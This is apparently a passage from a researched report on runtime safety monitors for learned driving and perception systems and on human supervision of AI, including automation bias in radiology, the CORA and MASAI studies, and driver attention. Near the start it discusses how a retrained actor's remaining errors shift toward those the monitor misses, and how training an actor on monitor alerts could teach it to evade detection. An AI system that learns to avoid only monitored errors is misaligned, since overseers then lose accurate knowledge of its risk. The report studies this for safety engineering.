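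Training still helped, since C5 with the monitor was safer than C1 with the monitor everywhere. A developer who compared only the first and last versions would therefore have noticed nothing wrong. If the developer had instead measured the monitor's performance with C2 and assumed it would be the same with C5, they would have predicted an average of 0.107 crashes per kilometre across the traffic levels, when the actual figure was 0.174.

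None of these rates applies to real cars. Even C5 crashed about every three and a half kilometres in normal traffic without the monitor, and all five versions came from one training run. Terrosi and colleagues present the result as proof that the effect can happen and do not estimate how common it is.

The monitor also raised many false alarms. With C5 and twice as many vehicles, it raised them in 0.8% of the simulation's time steps. At ten steps a second, that averages about one every 12 seconds, and a car that braked hard each time would be very unpleasant to ride in.

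### Which errors remain after training

A monitor can become less effective without making the car less safe. Suppose a learned driver makes 100 dangerous errors per million kilometres. In 90 it brakes too late for something in plain view, and in the other ten it pulls out in front of a fast vehicle coming from the side. The monitor always catches the first kind of error and never catches the second. Developers then retrain the driver, with one of two results.

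| Version | Errors the monitor catches | Errors it misses | Miss probability | Accidents per million km |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original driver | 90 | 10 | 10% | 10 |
| Retrained, brakes earlier | 20 | 10 | 33% | 10 |
| Retrained, brakes earlier but pulls out more boldly | 20 | 15 | 43% | 15 |

The driver that only learned to brake earlier makes 70% fewer errors, but the car has as many accidents as before because the monitor was already preventing all the accidents that the training removed. The bolder driver also makes far fewer errors than the original, but the car has 50% more accidents. Engineers who kept using the monitor's old miss probability of 10% would expect three or four accidents in either case.

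Terrosi and colleagues conclude that developers have to test the actor and monitor together after every change to the actor. This requirement removes much of the convenience of upgrading a learned actor while keeping the monitor fixed. They also ask whether using the monitor's alerts to train the actor would make matters worse. It plausibly would, because the actor would learn to avoid the errors that trigger an alert but get no such signal about the errors that don't.

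### Four ways to monitor learned perception

The monitor in this simulation judged the car's movements. Other monitors try to detect when a neural network has misread a particular image. Ferreira and colleagues survey the main methods.

Some monitors look for unfamiliar inputs. One method trains a second network to compress and rebuild the training images. If it rebuilds a new image badly, the image is probably unlike anything in the training set. However, two networks trained on the same images can learn different features, so the images the second network rebuilds badly may not be the ones the pedestrian detector handles badly. Other methods therefore measure how far the detector's internal values are from those it produced in training.

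A second approach is to estimate the network's uncertainty. A network's own confidence score is a poor measure of this, so a popular method is to run the network several times on the same image, with a different random selection of its units switched off each time. If the answers vary a lot, the monitor treats the result as doubtful. The repeated runs may take too long for a car, and Ferreira and colleagues find that the methods fast enough for real-time use do not estimate uncertainty reliably enough for safety-critical systems.

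Consistency checks compare a perception network's outputs with each other or with common sense. For example, a pedestrian should not be the size of a bus. Engineers can write such rules in ordinary code, so these checks are one of the few ways a conventional monitor can check learned perception directly. But the checks cannot catch a pedestrian the network never detects.

A monitor with independent sensors can catch a pedestrian that the network misses by comparing the network's interpretation of the scene with lidar measurements or the view from a second camera. This works well for checking geometry, such as whether something is in the road, but is little help in checking meaning, such as whether a sign shows 30 or 80.

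Ferreira and colleagues describe a simulation in which a neural network taxied an aircraft while four monitors checked it, combining other sensors, standard image processing and image reconstruction. In the test data, the monitors prevented every case in which the network would have steered the aircraft off the runway. The same combination would probably work less well in a city, because a runway has clear edges and little traffic.

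### Unfamiliar images and wrong answers

Most research on these monitors has tested whether they detect unfamiliar images. A typical test mixes images from the network's own data set with images of something else and counts how many of those the monitor rejects. A good score on this test doesn't show that the monitor catches the network's errors.

*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) separates three questions about a network that finds the runway during a landing. The first is whether the aircraft is within its specified operating conditions, which the system can often check from the aircraft's position and the weather. The second is whether the image resembles the training images. The third is whether the network will get this particular image wrong. Only the third question concerns the error itself, and it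 is the hardest to answer. Dario and colleagues also point out that researchers designed most detectors of unfamiliar input for networks that label a whole image, and very few for networks that locate objects in it, which cars and aircraft usually need.

In 2021, Ferreira and other researchers compared several published monitors on a common benchmark. Some did poorly despite good results in their original papers. Most monitors that flag unfamiliar inputs missed many of the network's errors and rejected many correct answers.

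Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026), in *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*, trained a monitor directly on an object detector's errors. They ran YOLOv8, a widely used detector, on about 64,000 photographs of people and labelled each photograph by whether the detector had missed anyone. The monitor learned to predict that label by comparing the detector's internal values with those of DINO, a large general-purpose vision network. The monitor rejects a photograph if the two networks' representations of it don't match.

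The researchers set the monitor to reject about 5% of the photographs that the detector handles correctly. They then counted how many of the people in the accepted photographs the detector had found.

| Monitor | People found, ordinary photographs | People found, rain, snow and fog | People found, average of six unusual kinds of image |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.3% | – | – |
| Three detectors of unfamiliar input | 65.1–65.5% | 67.3–68.3% | 29.8–32.8% |
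| Monitor trained on errors | 84.5% | 71.4% | 34.2% |

On ordinary photographs, the monitor trained on errors cut the share of missed people by more than half, while the detectors of unfamiliar input were hardly better than no monitor. This is strong evidence for training a monitor on the errors it is supposed to catch. The advantage mostly disappeared on unusual images. On average, the monitor was only 1.4 percentage points ahead of the best alternative on these images, and it was behind on sketches and handmade objects, although Zimmermann and colleagues describe their margins as large. The monitor therefore does best on the kind of image it was trained on, which is also where the person detector does best.

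Most of the unusual images were things like cartoons, paintings and tattoos, which matter little for driving. In bad weather, which matters a lot, the monitor still accepted photographs in which the detector had missed more than a quarter of the people. The figures don't estimate how often a car would miss a pedestrian, because the photographs did not come from cars, many of the people in them may have been small or partly hidden, and the test counted a person as missed if the detector drew the box badly. Still, they are far above the miss probability of one in 10,000 that a safety case might need.

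A 5% rejection rate is also high for a car. If its camera takes ten images a second, the monitor would reject a good one every two seconds on average. The car could ignore single rejections and act only after several in a row, but it would react later to real errors.

### Errors that matter to the car

Missing a stopped car in one frame is usually harmless at 80 metres but may cause a crash at 20. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) therefore separates hazardous misses, which lead to a collision with the stopped car, from ordinary ones. It argues that a monitor should ideally intervene only for hazardous misses.

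To measure how well a monitor prevents harm, researchers have to run a whole vehicle, usually a simulated one, through the same situations with and without the monitor. Ferreira and colleagues list three quantities to report: the safety gained, the hazard that remains, and the availability lost to needless interventions. Few studies test whole vehicles, and most use stored images instead. The survey cites evidence that tests on stored images make a system look safer than simulated driving does, because some safety violations appear only once the network's output affects where the car goes next.

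The survey also finds too little research on what the car should do after an alert. In many studies the monitor only raises an alert, although pulling over safely may require the perception that has just failed.

### A conventional obstacle detector with known limits

A monitor can do one important task, detecting obstacles, without learned perception. *Verifiable Obstacle Detection* (Bansal, Kim and colleagues, 2022) points out that to avoid hitting an obstacle, a car needs to know which parts of the road are occupied, but not what the obstacle is. Recognising a cyclist mainly helps the car predict where the cyclist will go and drive smoothly.

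Researchers analysed an existing algorithm that finds obstacles in lidar data. A lidar sends out a column of beams at fixed angles. On a flat road, each beam hits the ground a little farther away than the one below it, and a line between neighbouring hits is level. When a beam hits something upright, the line becomes steep. If the slope changes by more than 10 degrees, the algorithm labels the point as an obstacle.

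Because the algorithm uses simple geometry, the researchers could prove how tall an obstacle must be for the algorithm to detect it at a given distance. They also covered obstacles that lean, obstacles that start above the ground (such as the body of a car) and roads that change slope. For the main lidar in a public Waymo data set, the minimum detectable height was below half a metre everywhere within the sensor's 75-metre range.

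Bansal, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Perception Simplex*, used the limit in a monitor. It compares the obstacles from the lidar algorithm with the objects that the car's neural networks have found. If the networks have missed an obstacle that the car might hit, the monitor brakes. It can guarantee to stop in time for a stationary obstacle if the car stays below

$$v_{\text{safe}} = \sqrt{(aL)^2 + 2aD} - aL$$

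where a is the braking deceleration, L the delay before braking and D the distance available for stopping. In the researchers' simulation, the obstacle was a stationary car whose rear was 0.75 metres high, and the lidar had fewer beams than Waymo's. With a deceleration of 7.5 metres per second squared and a delay of 0.01 seconds, the safe speed was 17.7 metres per second, or 64 km/h. This corresponds to a stopping distance of about 21 metres.

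The assumed delay is optimistic, because the monitor's software took up to about 0.05 seconds in the researchers' measurements and brakes need time to build up pressure. With a total delay of 0.35 seconds, the safe speed falls to about 55 km/h.

The simulated car behaved as the proof predicted. The researchers hid the obstacle from the networks, and below the safe speed the monitored car crashed no more often than a car that braked fully from the start. Above that speed, it crashed more often.

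The researchers also tested the algorithm on real lidar data from 16 clear-weather scenes. Of 7,565 labelled obstacles that posed a collision risk, the automatic evaluation counted 7,402 as detected. The researchers inspected the other 163 by hand and concluded that none was a real miss. In 153 cases they judged that the label was larger than the real object or in the wrong place, and in the other ten the algorithm had found the object but split it into pieces.

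If the 7,565 cases were independent, zero misses would support a miss probability below about one in 2,500 with 95% confidence. But many show the same vehicle in successive frames, so the evidence is weaker. The result is still far better than anything the learned monitors above achieved, though on an easier task.

### What the lidar monitor cannot see

The guarantee depends on the laser light returning to the sensor. Fog scatters it, and very dark, shiny or transparent surfaces may not send enough of it back. Bansal and colleagues' rule of thumb is that haze cuts the range to a tenth and dense fog to a hundredth. Waymo's 75 metres would become 7.5 metres in haze and 75 centimetres in dense fog. The algorithm also needs its lowest beam to hit the road in front of the obstacle, and that lidar's lowest beam reaches the ground 6.7 metres away. The monitor would therefore cover less than a metre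 of road in haze and none in dense fog. Extra sensors mounted lower on the car could cover the near zone, but fog would still limit the range.

Narrow objects can fall between beams. At 75 metres an obstacle has to be nearly 18 centimetres wide, so the monitor may detect a lamp post only when the car gets closer.

The proof also covers only the step of the program that separates obstacles from the road. The working monitor then groups the points and filters out noise to reduce false alarms. A filter that is too aggressive could delete a real obstacle that the proven step had found.

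A bigger gap is that the guarantee covers only obstacles that are stationary or moving away, which excludes a child who runs into the road and a car that pulls out from a side street. The monitor will brake for them if the networks miss them, but nobody has proved that it will brake in time.

The monitor also does not intervene if the networks have detected the obstacle and the car drives at it anyway. The researchers explain that if a deer jumps out, hitting it may be safer than swerving or stopping in heavy traffic, and the monitor cannot determine which is safer. But the design also means that the monitor does not catch errors of prediction and planning. Uber's software made prediction errors in Tempe, so this monitor might have counted Elaine Herzberg as detected and done nothing.

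### Ground-collision avoidance in fighter aircraft

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), a conventional monitor that the US Air Force began fitting to F-16 fighters in 2014, has a good record in service. It applies the Simplex idea with a human pilot as the actor. The system continually predicts the path the aircraft would follow if it pulled up immediately and compares that path with a stored terrain map. If the two come too close, it rolls the wings level and pulls up.

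By 2019, the Air Force and the manufacturer, Lockheed Martin, had credited Auto GCAS with saving seven aircraft and eight pilots. In one 2016 case, a student pilot passed out in a hard turn and the aircraft dived towards the ground until the system recovered it.

The designers of the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) ranked avoiding the ground third, after doing no harm and not getting in the pilot's way. Fighter pilots fly low on purpose, and they would switch off a system that kept interrupting them. Auto GCAS therefore waits until almost the last moment, when a conscious pilot who knew about the danger would already have pulled up.

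Automatic ground-collision avoidance works under unusually good conditions. Mountains don't move, the aircraft knows its position accurately, and a pull-up is nearly always safer than hitting the ground. The system does not have to recognise anything, but it doesn't protect against other aircraft or anything else missing from its map. The number of aircraft saved does not give a miss probability, because that requires knowing how many times the system should have acted and did not.

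### Emergency braking on the road

Automatic emergency braking has a much larger record, from millions of cars. In 2017, Jessica Cicchino of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an insurer-funded US research body, compared the crash rates of cars with and without it. Cars with a collision warning and automatic braking ran into the vehicle ahead 50% less often and had 56% fewer such crashes with injuries. Cars with only the warning ran into the vehicle ahead 27% less often. The difference suggests that a monitor that can act prevents many crashes that a warning alone does not.

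Newer automatic braking systems prevent somewhat more crashes than older ones. PARTS, a data-sharing partnership between carmakers and the US government, reported in 2025 that automatic braking reduced front-to-rear crashes by 46% in cars from model years 2015 to 2017 and by 52% in those from 2021 to 2023.

The results for pedestrians are weaker. Cicchino found in 2022 that braking systems designed to detect pedestrians reduced crashes with them by about 27%. The reduction was about a third in daylight and on lit roads at night, but she found no benefit on unlit roads at night, on roads with speed limits of 50 mph or more, or while the car was turning. PARTS found a reduction of only 9% for a broader group that included cyclists. A large share of US pedestrian deaths happen in the dark, where the systems have helped least, which is one reason the US braking standard, FMVSS 127, includes night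 tests.

False activations are harder to count, because a driver whose car brakes for no reason and hits nothing seldom reports it. In 2022 NHTSA opened an investigation into about 1.7 million Hondas after 278 complaints of unexpected braking, six of them about a collision with minor injuries. The true number of false activations was certainly higher. But the studies of front-to-rear crashes also looked at whether equipped cars were hit from behind more often, so if false activations had caused many serious crashes, the overall crash reductions would have been smaller.

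Automatic emergency braking clearly prevents more harm than it causes for human drivers, although it misses around half of rear-end crashes and a larger share of pedestrian crashes. A safety case that needed a miss probability of one in 10,000 could not rely on it. It is still worth having because it can prevent crashes even if a safety case gives it no credit.

Only part of this evidence concerns learned monitors. Many of the cars in the 2017 study used radar or simple laser sensors to measure the distance to the vehicle ahead, which takes little or no machine learning. Pedestrian detection relies much more heavily on learned recognition, and its record is weaker. But pedestrians are harder to detect by any method, so this doesn't mean conventional code would do better.

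### Why a learned driver is a different case

Human drivers often hit the car ahead because they are looking at something else. That car may be in plain view, where a camera or radar can easily detect it. The monitor's weaknesses are then almost unrelated to the driver's, which is ideal for a monitor.

A machine-learning system that drives a car isn't distracted by a phone, so it would avoid many of the crashes that emergency braking now prevents. A larger share of its remaining errors would come from scenes that are hard to interpret, such as a person in dark clothes on an unlit road. A monitor that also uses machine learning is likely to have difficulty with the same scenes.

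Suppose a braking system prevents 60% of crashes in easy scenes and 10% in difficult ones. If four in five human drivers' crashes happen in easy scenes, the system prevents 50% of their crashes. If only one in ten of a learned driver's crashes happens in an easy scene, the same system prevents 15%. We therefore cannot use the field record of emergency braking to estimate the miss probability for a self-driving car, just as we could not use the monitor's performance with C2 to estimate it for C5.

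The overlap may be smaller if the monitor uses different sensors. Radar and heat-sensing cameras work in the dark, so a learned monitor that uses them could catch errors that a camera-based driver makes at night. But no public field data show which crashes such a monitor prevents and which the learned driver would have avoided anyway. Companies that operate driverless cars could measure this by replaying recorded trips in simulation without the monitor, much as Terrosi and colleagues did.

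### When each kind of monitor has the advantage

A conventional monitor is the better choice when the danger depends mainly on position, distance or speed, and stopping or pulling up is nearly always safe, as with mountains, walls, factory robots and stationary cars. Retraining the actor doesn't change the monitor's limits, and engineers can find those limits before anyone gets hurt. A conventional monitor can still perform badly in complex traffic. The one in the CARLA simulation had its own lidar but missed between a quarter and nearly half of the crashes.

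Learned monitors have the advantage when the danger depends on what something is or what it is about to do. A lidar check cannot tell that a person at the kerb is about to step out, or that a driver's eyes have closed. The case for a learned monitor is strongest when the actor is human, because people and neural networks tend to fail for different reasons, and weaker when the actor is another network with similar sensors and training data.

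False interventions matter more as actors improve, and this can change which monitor is safer. Suppose a learned monitor prevents 90% of an actor's dangerous errors, a conventional one prevents 70%, and one false intervention in 100,000 causes harm. If the actor makes a dangerous error every 10,000 hours, the learned monitor is safer as long as it makes fewer than two more false interventions per hour than the conventional one. If the actor makes one every million hours, that limit falls to one more every 50 hours.

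A car can also have both monitors, with the learned one as an extra that the safety case does not rely on. Together they miss fewer dangers than either does alone, but they also cause more false interventions, and both may miss the same person in fog or darkness.

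## How well people supervise learned systems

Many safety rules rely on a person to catch a learned component's mistakes. The FDA is more lenient with advice that a doctor has time to review, and EASA's Level 2 requires that the pilot be able to override every action.

A person supervising a learned system may review its recommendations or monitor it as it runs. A radiologist who sees a model's suggestion beside each mammogram judges every suggestion before anyone acts on it. The driver of a car that steers itself watches a system that nearly always works and has to notice when it suddenly fails.

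Automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated suggestions, is the main problem in the radiologist's job. In a 2010 review, Parasuraman and Manzey explained it as a problem of how people allocate attention, according to *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026). If a model is right in 99 cases out of 100, checking every case finds one error per hundred checks, and a person who stops checking saves a lot of time and seldom sees a bad result.

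The driver's job is harder to sustain. In the 1940s the psychologist Norman Mackworth asked people to watch a pointer that moved around a dial in regular steps and to report the rare double jumps. They missed noticeably more of these jumps after the first half-hour.

### Experiments with wrong advice

The best-known medical experiment is reported in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch and colleagues, 2023). In it, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks, after seeing suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI and clinical reasoning, gives the results by the radiologists' level of experience.

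| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was correct | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the very experienced radiologists got most of these cases wrong. But the table compares readings made with wrong suggestions to readings made with correct ones, rather than to unaided readings, so part of the gap reflects the help radiologists got from correct advice. The researchers also made up the suggestions, which were wrong in 12 of 40 cases, and a real product would rarely be wrong that often.

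Experience gave more protection in a small study of brain scans, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*. When the AI marked an aneurysm that wasn't there, the share of scans rated as unremarkable fell from 63% to 23% among inexperienced readers but stayed at 63% among very experienced readers.

A missing alert can do as much damage as a false one. Yan Chen's team at the University of Nottingham had ten mammogram readers assess 60 cases without AI and again six weeks later with a commercial AI tool. According to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, the readers' median sensitivity for cancers the tool missed fell from 71% without it to 39% with it. But their specificity rose from 21% to 39% in cancer-free cases where the tool had marked something. Readers can examine a false mark and dismiss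 it, but nothing on the screen draws their attention to a cancer the tool has missed.

Other studies report much lower rates of harm. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathologists estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue samples, and wrong AI advice overturned a correct judgement in 38 of 560 assessments (about 7%). Time pressure did not make this more frequent, but it seemed to make the resulting errors larger. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports that in 0.6% of 5,264 observations, pathologists were less accurate after seeing the AI's answer.

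The 0.6% is reassuring about the product but less so about the pathologists as supervisors, because the model was wrong in only 120 of the observations and they had few chances to be misled. In 12 of those 120, or 10%, adopting the wrong AI answer met the study's strict definition of harm. A safety case that relies on the pathologist needs a rate like the 10%, the probability that the pathologist misses an error when the model makes one.

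*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) provides the data to calculate such a rate for a language model. The researchers built CORA, a system that answers dermatology questions and cites its sources, and tested it with 46 physicians. Each physician answered a question alone, then saw CORA's answer and could change their own. Seeing CORA's answers raised their accuracy from 70.8% to 82.6%.

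The published counts imply that CORA was wrong in 92 of the 736 decisions. The physicians had the right answer in 48 of those 92 before they saw CORA's and in only 31 afterwards, so as monitors they missed two-thirds of its errors.

The citations made this worse. When physicians had the right answer and CORA had the wrong one, they kept their own in 23 of 25 cases if they saw no citation that supported CORA's, but in only 8 of 23 if at least one seemed to. CORA's answers were more often right when its citations supported them, but a physician who treats a relevant-looking source as proof has not really checked the answer.

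Supervision can also fail after the person has judged the image correctly. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* describes a simulation in which trainee radiologists received AI risk estimates. In 19.4% of the cases they categorized correctly despite a wrong estimate, the trainees still changed the patient's management plan to follow the AI.

### People with AI against the better of the two

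CORA was right in about 87.5% of the decisions, so the physicians who used it did worse than CORA would have done alone. This is a common result. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. The combination beat people alone by 0.64 standard deviations (Hedges' g) but trailed whichever did better alone, people or AI, by 0.23.

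When people were better than the AI, the two together beat either alone by 0.46, but the combination did 0.54 worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know when to trust their own judgement. Two experiments with the same design illustrate this and appear in the table alongside three tests with doctors.

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
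|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying birds in images | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Dermatology questions with CORA | 71% | 87.5% | 83% |
| Diagnostic reasoning with GPT-4 | 74% | 92% | 76% |
| Diagnosis with a custom GPT | 75% | 90% | 82–85% |

The GPT-4 figures come from a trial by Goh and colleagues with 50 physicians, which Sánchez describes. *From Tool to Teammate*, a trial with 70 clinicians, is the source of the last row. In that trial, the AI summarized where it and the clinician agreed and disagreed. This seems to have worked better than just giving doctors a chatbot, and the remaining gap between these clinicians and the AI alone was not statistically significant.

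In *AutoAnalysis*, published in October 2026, the same three researchers updated their analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to find and analyse the studies (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026). They report that people with AI outperformed people alone by an effect size of 0.53, based on 420 papers, but trailed whichever of the two did better alone, the people or the AI, by 0.35. Only 171 of the 1,955 effect sizes allow the second comparison, and the experiments differ a lot. Still, the update shares very few studies with the earlier analysis, so the agreement between them is good evidence that people with AI do worse than the better of the two alone.

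*Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026) found that people did better with AI help even on questions the AI could not solve alone, so people don't simply copy the AI. But as models keep improving, they outperform people on more tasks, and on those tasks a human reviewer tends to lower average performance.

Safety depends on how severe errors are as well as on average accuracy. Suppose a model working alone makes 50 minor errors and one fatal error in 1,000 cases, and a reviewer adds 20 minor errors but catches the fatal one. The reviewer lowers average accuracy but is still worth having. The meta-analyses don't show how often this happens, because they mostly pool overall scores without separating rare, severe errors.

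### The MASAI trial

In breast screening, a model's risk score can also determine how many radiologists read each mammogram. The MASAI trial in Sweden tested this by randomly assigning 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or to the usual reading by two radiologists. In the AI group, a model scored each mammogram's risk from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10, according to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*. The model also helped the radiologists detect suspicious areas.

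Only one radiologist read each mammogram in about 90% of cases, so there were roughly 1.1 readings per woman on average instead of 2. This 45% reduction is close to the 44% that the trial measured.

| Result | With AI | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers detected per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

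Interval cancers are those that doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next round, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening. They are the trial's best measure of what the readers missed. Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson (2026) report in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* that the rate with AI was 0.88 times the usual rate (confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The trial ruled out an increase of 20% or more, as it was designed to do. It did not show that AI reduces interval cancers, and it did not measure deaths or the detection of cancers that would never have caused harm.

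MASAI is the strongest evidence in this area that people and a learned component can work well together. The model performs a form of oversight, since its score determines which mammograms a second radiologist reads. If a cancer gets a low score, only one radiologist reads the mammogram, probably with no mark on the image, and the Nottingham readers did worst under those conditions.

A new version of the model also changes who gets that second reading. In a retrospective comparison, the version used in MASAI gave the top score to 87.1% of cancers found by screening, and a newer version gave it to 93.5%. The share of interval cancers given the top score stayed at about 45%. Sorting could also affect the radiologists. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* warns that a reading list with an unusually high share of cancers may unconsciously shift the point at which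 a radiologist calls an image suspicious.

### Later screening studies

Results from Denmark, Germany and Spain mostly point in the same direction, though none of the three studies assigned women at random. The Danish and German figures come from *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*, and the Spanish ones from AuntMinnie's *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload*.

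| Country | Cancers detected | False alarms | Radiologists' workload |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denmark | 7.0 to 8.2 per 1,000 | False positives fell from 2.39% to 1.63% | Down by a third |
| Germany | 5.7 to 6.7 per 1,000 | Recalls roughly unchanged | Not given |
| Spain | Up 15% | Recalls up almost 15% | Down by almost two-thirds |

The Spanish study went furthest in removing people, because it tested a strategy that treated low-risk mammograms as normal without anyone reading them. It was also the one in which more women had to come back for further tests. Both the saved work and the extra recalls matter to a screening programme.

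A UK trial that will enrol 700,000 women at 30 sites is testing whether AI can replace the second reader of mammograms (Yesil, 2026, *AI Replaces Second Mammogram Readers in UK Trial*). In *Real potential but not a quick fix*, the Royal College of Radiologists welcomes the trial but says it won't solve the immediate shortage of radiologists.

A model can also flag people for extra checks after the normal process has cleared them. In the ScreenTrustMRI trial, a model selected women with negative mammograms but a high predicted risk of cancer. Hall (2026), in *Can AI Risk Prediction Optimize the Use of Supplemental MRI*, reports that "early detection failure" was less than a fifth as common among selected women who had an MRI as among selected women who did not. This role is easier to justify than clearing mammograms automatically, because a woman the model misses still gets the usual care.

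### Attention and takeover in cars

Partial automation steers and controls the speed while the driver supervises, so it depends on the second kind of supervision. In a 2021 field study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, volunteers drove cars with such features for a month. Those with Volvo's partial automation were more than twice as likely to show signs of disengagement, such as using a phone or taking both hands off the wheel, at the end of the month as at the beginning.

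Drivers also need time to take over. Zhang and colleagues combined 129 studies in 2019 and found a mean takeover time of about 2.7 seconds, during which a car at 100 km/h travels 75 metres. Drivers took longer when they were holding a device or looking at something other than the road. Many of these studies measured the response to a takeover request, but a driver who supervises partial automation may get no request, because the car doesn't detect its own mistake.

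Drivers supervising an automated car can watch the road and still not be ready to act. In a 2018 test-track study by Victor and colleagues, 76 people supervised a car that drove almost perfectly for about half an hour and then failed to avoid a stationary car or a large bag in its lane. Reminders kept the drivers' eyes on the road and hands on the wheel, but 21 of them (28%) crashed into an object they were looking at. Many had apparently expected the car to avoid it. Because the study tested one unusual event on a test track, it can't be used to estimate how often drivers would fail to intervene on ordinary roads.

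Crash data don't show that this kind of supervision makes driving safer. IIHS (2024) compared Nissan and BMW cars with and without partial automation. Insurance claims fell with automatic emergency braking, but partial automation brought no clear further reduction. In police records, Nissans with the full system had 62% fewer front-to-rear crashes than cars with no crash avoidance features, compared with 54% fewer for Nissans with only emergency braking and adaptive cruise control. But this difference was just as large on slow roads, where drivers seldom use the system, and it was largest in the dark, when the better headlights on many of the cars with partial automation may have helped.

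The records don't show whether the system was on at the time of a crash, or that partial automation causes more crashes. Newer systems may also be better. For comparison, IIHS's *Safety benefits stack up from driver assistance features* (2026) reports that safety benefits grow in newer Mazdas as makers add and update crash avoidance features. With these features, the person drives and the machine has the job of waiting for a rare emergency and stepping in.

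### Cameras that watch the driver

Carmakers increasingly use cameras with learned gaze tracking to check that drivers are supervising the car's automation. This measures attention more directly than the older method of sensing small movements of the steering wheel, which a driver can make while reading a phone. When the American Automobile Association compared the two methods in 2022, the camera systems warned inattentive drivers about 50 seconds sooner on average.

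Warnings change behaviour, though not always as intended. In a 2024 IIHS study, 14 people spent a month driving a Tesla with Autopilot, whose reminders relied on the steering wheel. Over the month, the drivers got better at responding before the warnings escalated. They also partly learned how long they could be inattentive before that happened, and they looked away and did other things more often around the time of each warning.

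A camera makes this harder but can't detect whether the driver is ready to act. Suppose a driver looks away 30% of the time, misses every failure that happens then, and misses 28% of failures while looking, as in the test-track study. The driver misses about 50% of failures overall. If a camera system cuts the time spent looking away to 10%, the share missed falls to about 35%. Driver monitoring therefore makes partial automation less dangerous, but even a driver who never looked away would miss 28% of failures, which is too many for a reliable fallback.

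### What people add and how to preserve it

One argument for human supervision is that people and models make different errors. The Nottingham study supports this, because readers working alone found 71% of the cancers that the tool missed. Models can also find cancers that readers miss. In *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms*, a model correctly marked 16 of 46 cancers that were diagnosed after a negative screening result. Combining people and models could therefore bring a large benefit, but much of it is lost when the reader sees the model's output too early.

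People may also have information that the model lacks. A radiologist might know that the patient recently had surgery on the breast, and a driver might recognise that a police officer is waving traffic into the wrong lane. This is a strong reason to let people intervene, but it doesn't mean they will intervene well when they have less information than the model.

Another argument for human supervision is that somebody should have to answer for a decision that injures a patient. Dratsch told RSNA, the radiologists' society, that making users feel accountable can reduce automation bias. But Sánchez points out that clinicians may be liable for misdiagnosis if they follow a wrong recommendation, and may also be liable for ignoring a correct one. If they had little chance of catching an error, holding them responsible doesn't prevent the injury, although it does give the patient someone to sue.

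The most promising design keeps the human and AI judgements independent. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes the Swedish ScreenTrustCAD study, in which two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI's result, so it could not lead them to dismiss a suspicion at the first reading. If the AI's score was above a set limit, the case went to a consensus discussion even when neither radiologist had flagged it. This takes more work than MASAI's approach because two people still read every mammogram.

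Asking people to commit to an answer before they see the AI's is easier but seems to protect less against errors. The physicians who used CORA did this and still missed most of its errors. In the trial with the custom GPT, whether the AI or the clinician went first made no significant difference.

Explanations alone don't solve the problem either. In a randomised study that *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises, biased AI advice reduced clinicians' accuracy, and visual explanations did not eliminate the effect. Explanations may work better if people find out afterwards whether they or the AI was right. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-analysed the 74 papers in the 2024 meta-analysis. When people got explanations without feedback, the human–AI combination did worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.31. When they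 got both explanations and feedback, the combination did better by 0.3, though the uncertainty range included zero. Only ten of the papers included any feedback and none varied it experimentally, so adding feedback is worth testing but is not yet an established remedy.

Feedback is hard to provide in screening, where a missed cancer may take two years to be discovered, and harder still in a car that seldom fails. Airports deal with a similar problem by inserting images of weapons into X-ray scans of real luggage and immediately telling screeners whether they caught them. Hospitals could do the same with mammograms whose diagnosis is known, including some with wrong AI marks. Staff would then see the model's errors more often, and the hospital could measure how many they catch.

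The case for general training about AI is weaker. Sánchez describes a trial in which 44 physicians had all completed a 20-hour course in AI literacy, and wrong suggestions from a language model still made their reasoning worse. The trial had no untrained group, so the course may have helped somewhat, but it didn't fully protect them from this effect.

Supervisors also need to keep the skills they would use to spot an error. At four Polish centres, experienced doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of colonoscopies done without AI before the centres introduced AI assistance, and in 22.4% of those done without it afterwards. The study only compared two three-month periods, so something else may have changed. If the effect is real, a hospital that counts on its doctors to catch the AI's mistakes should have them do some procedures without it.
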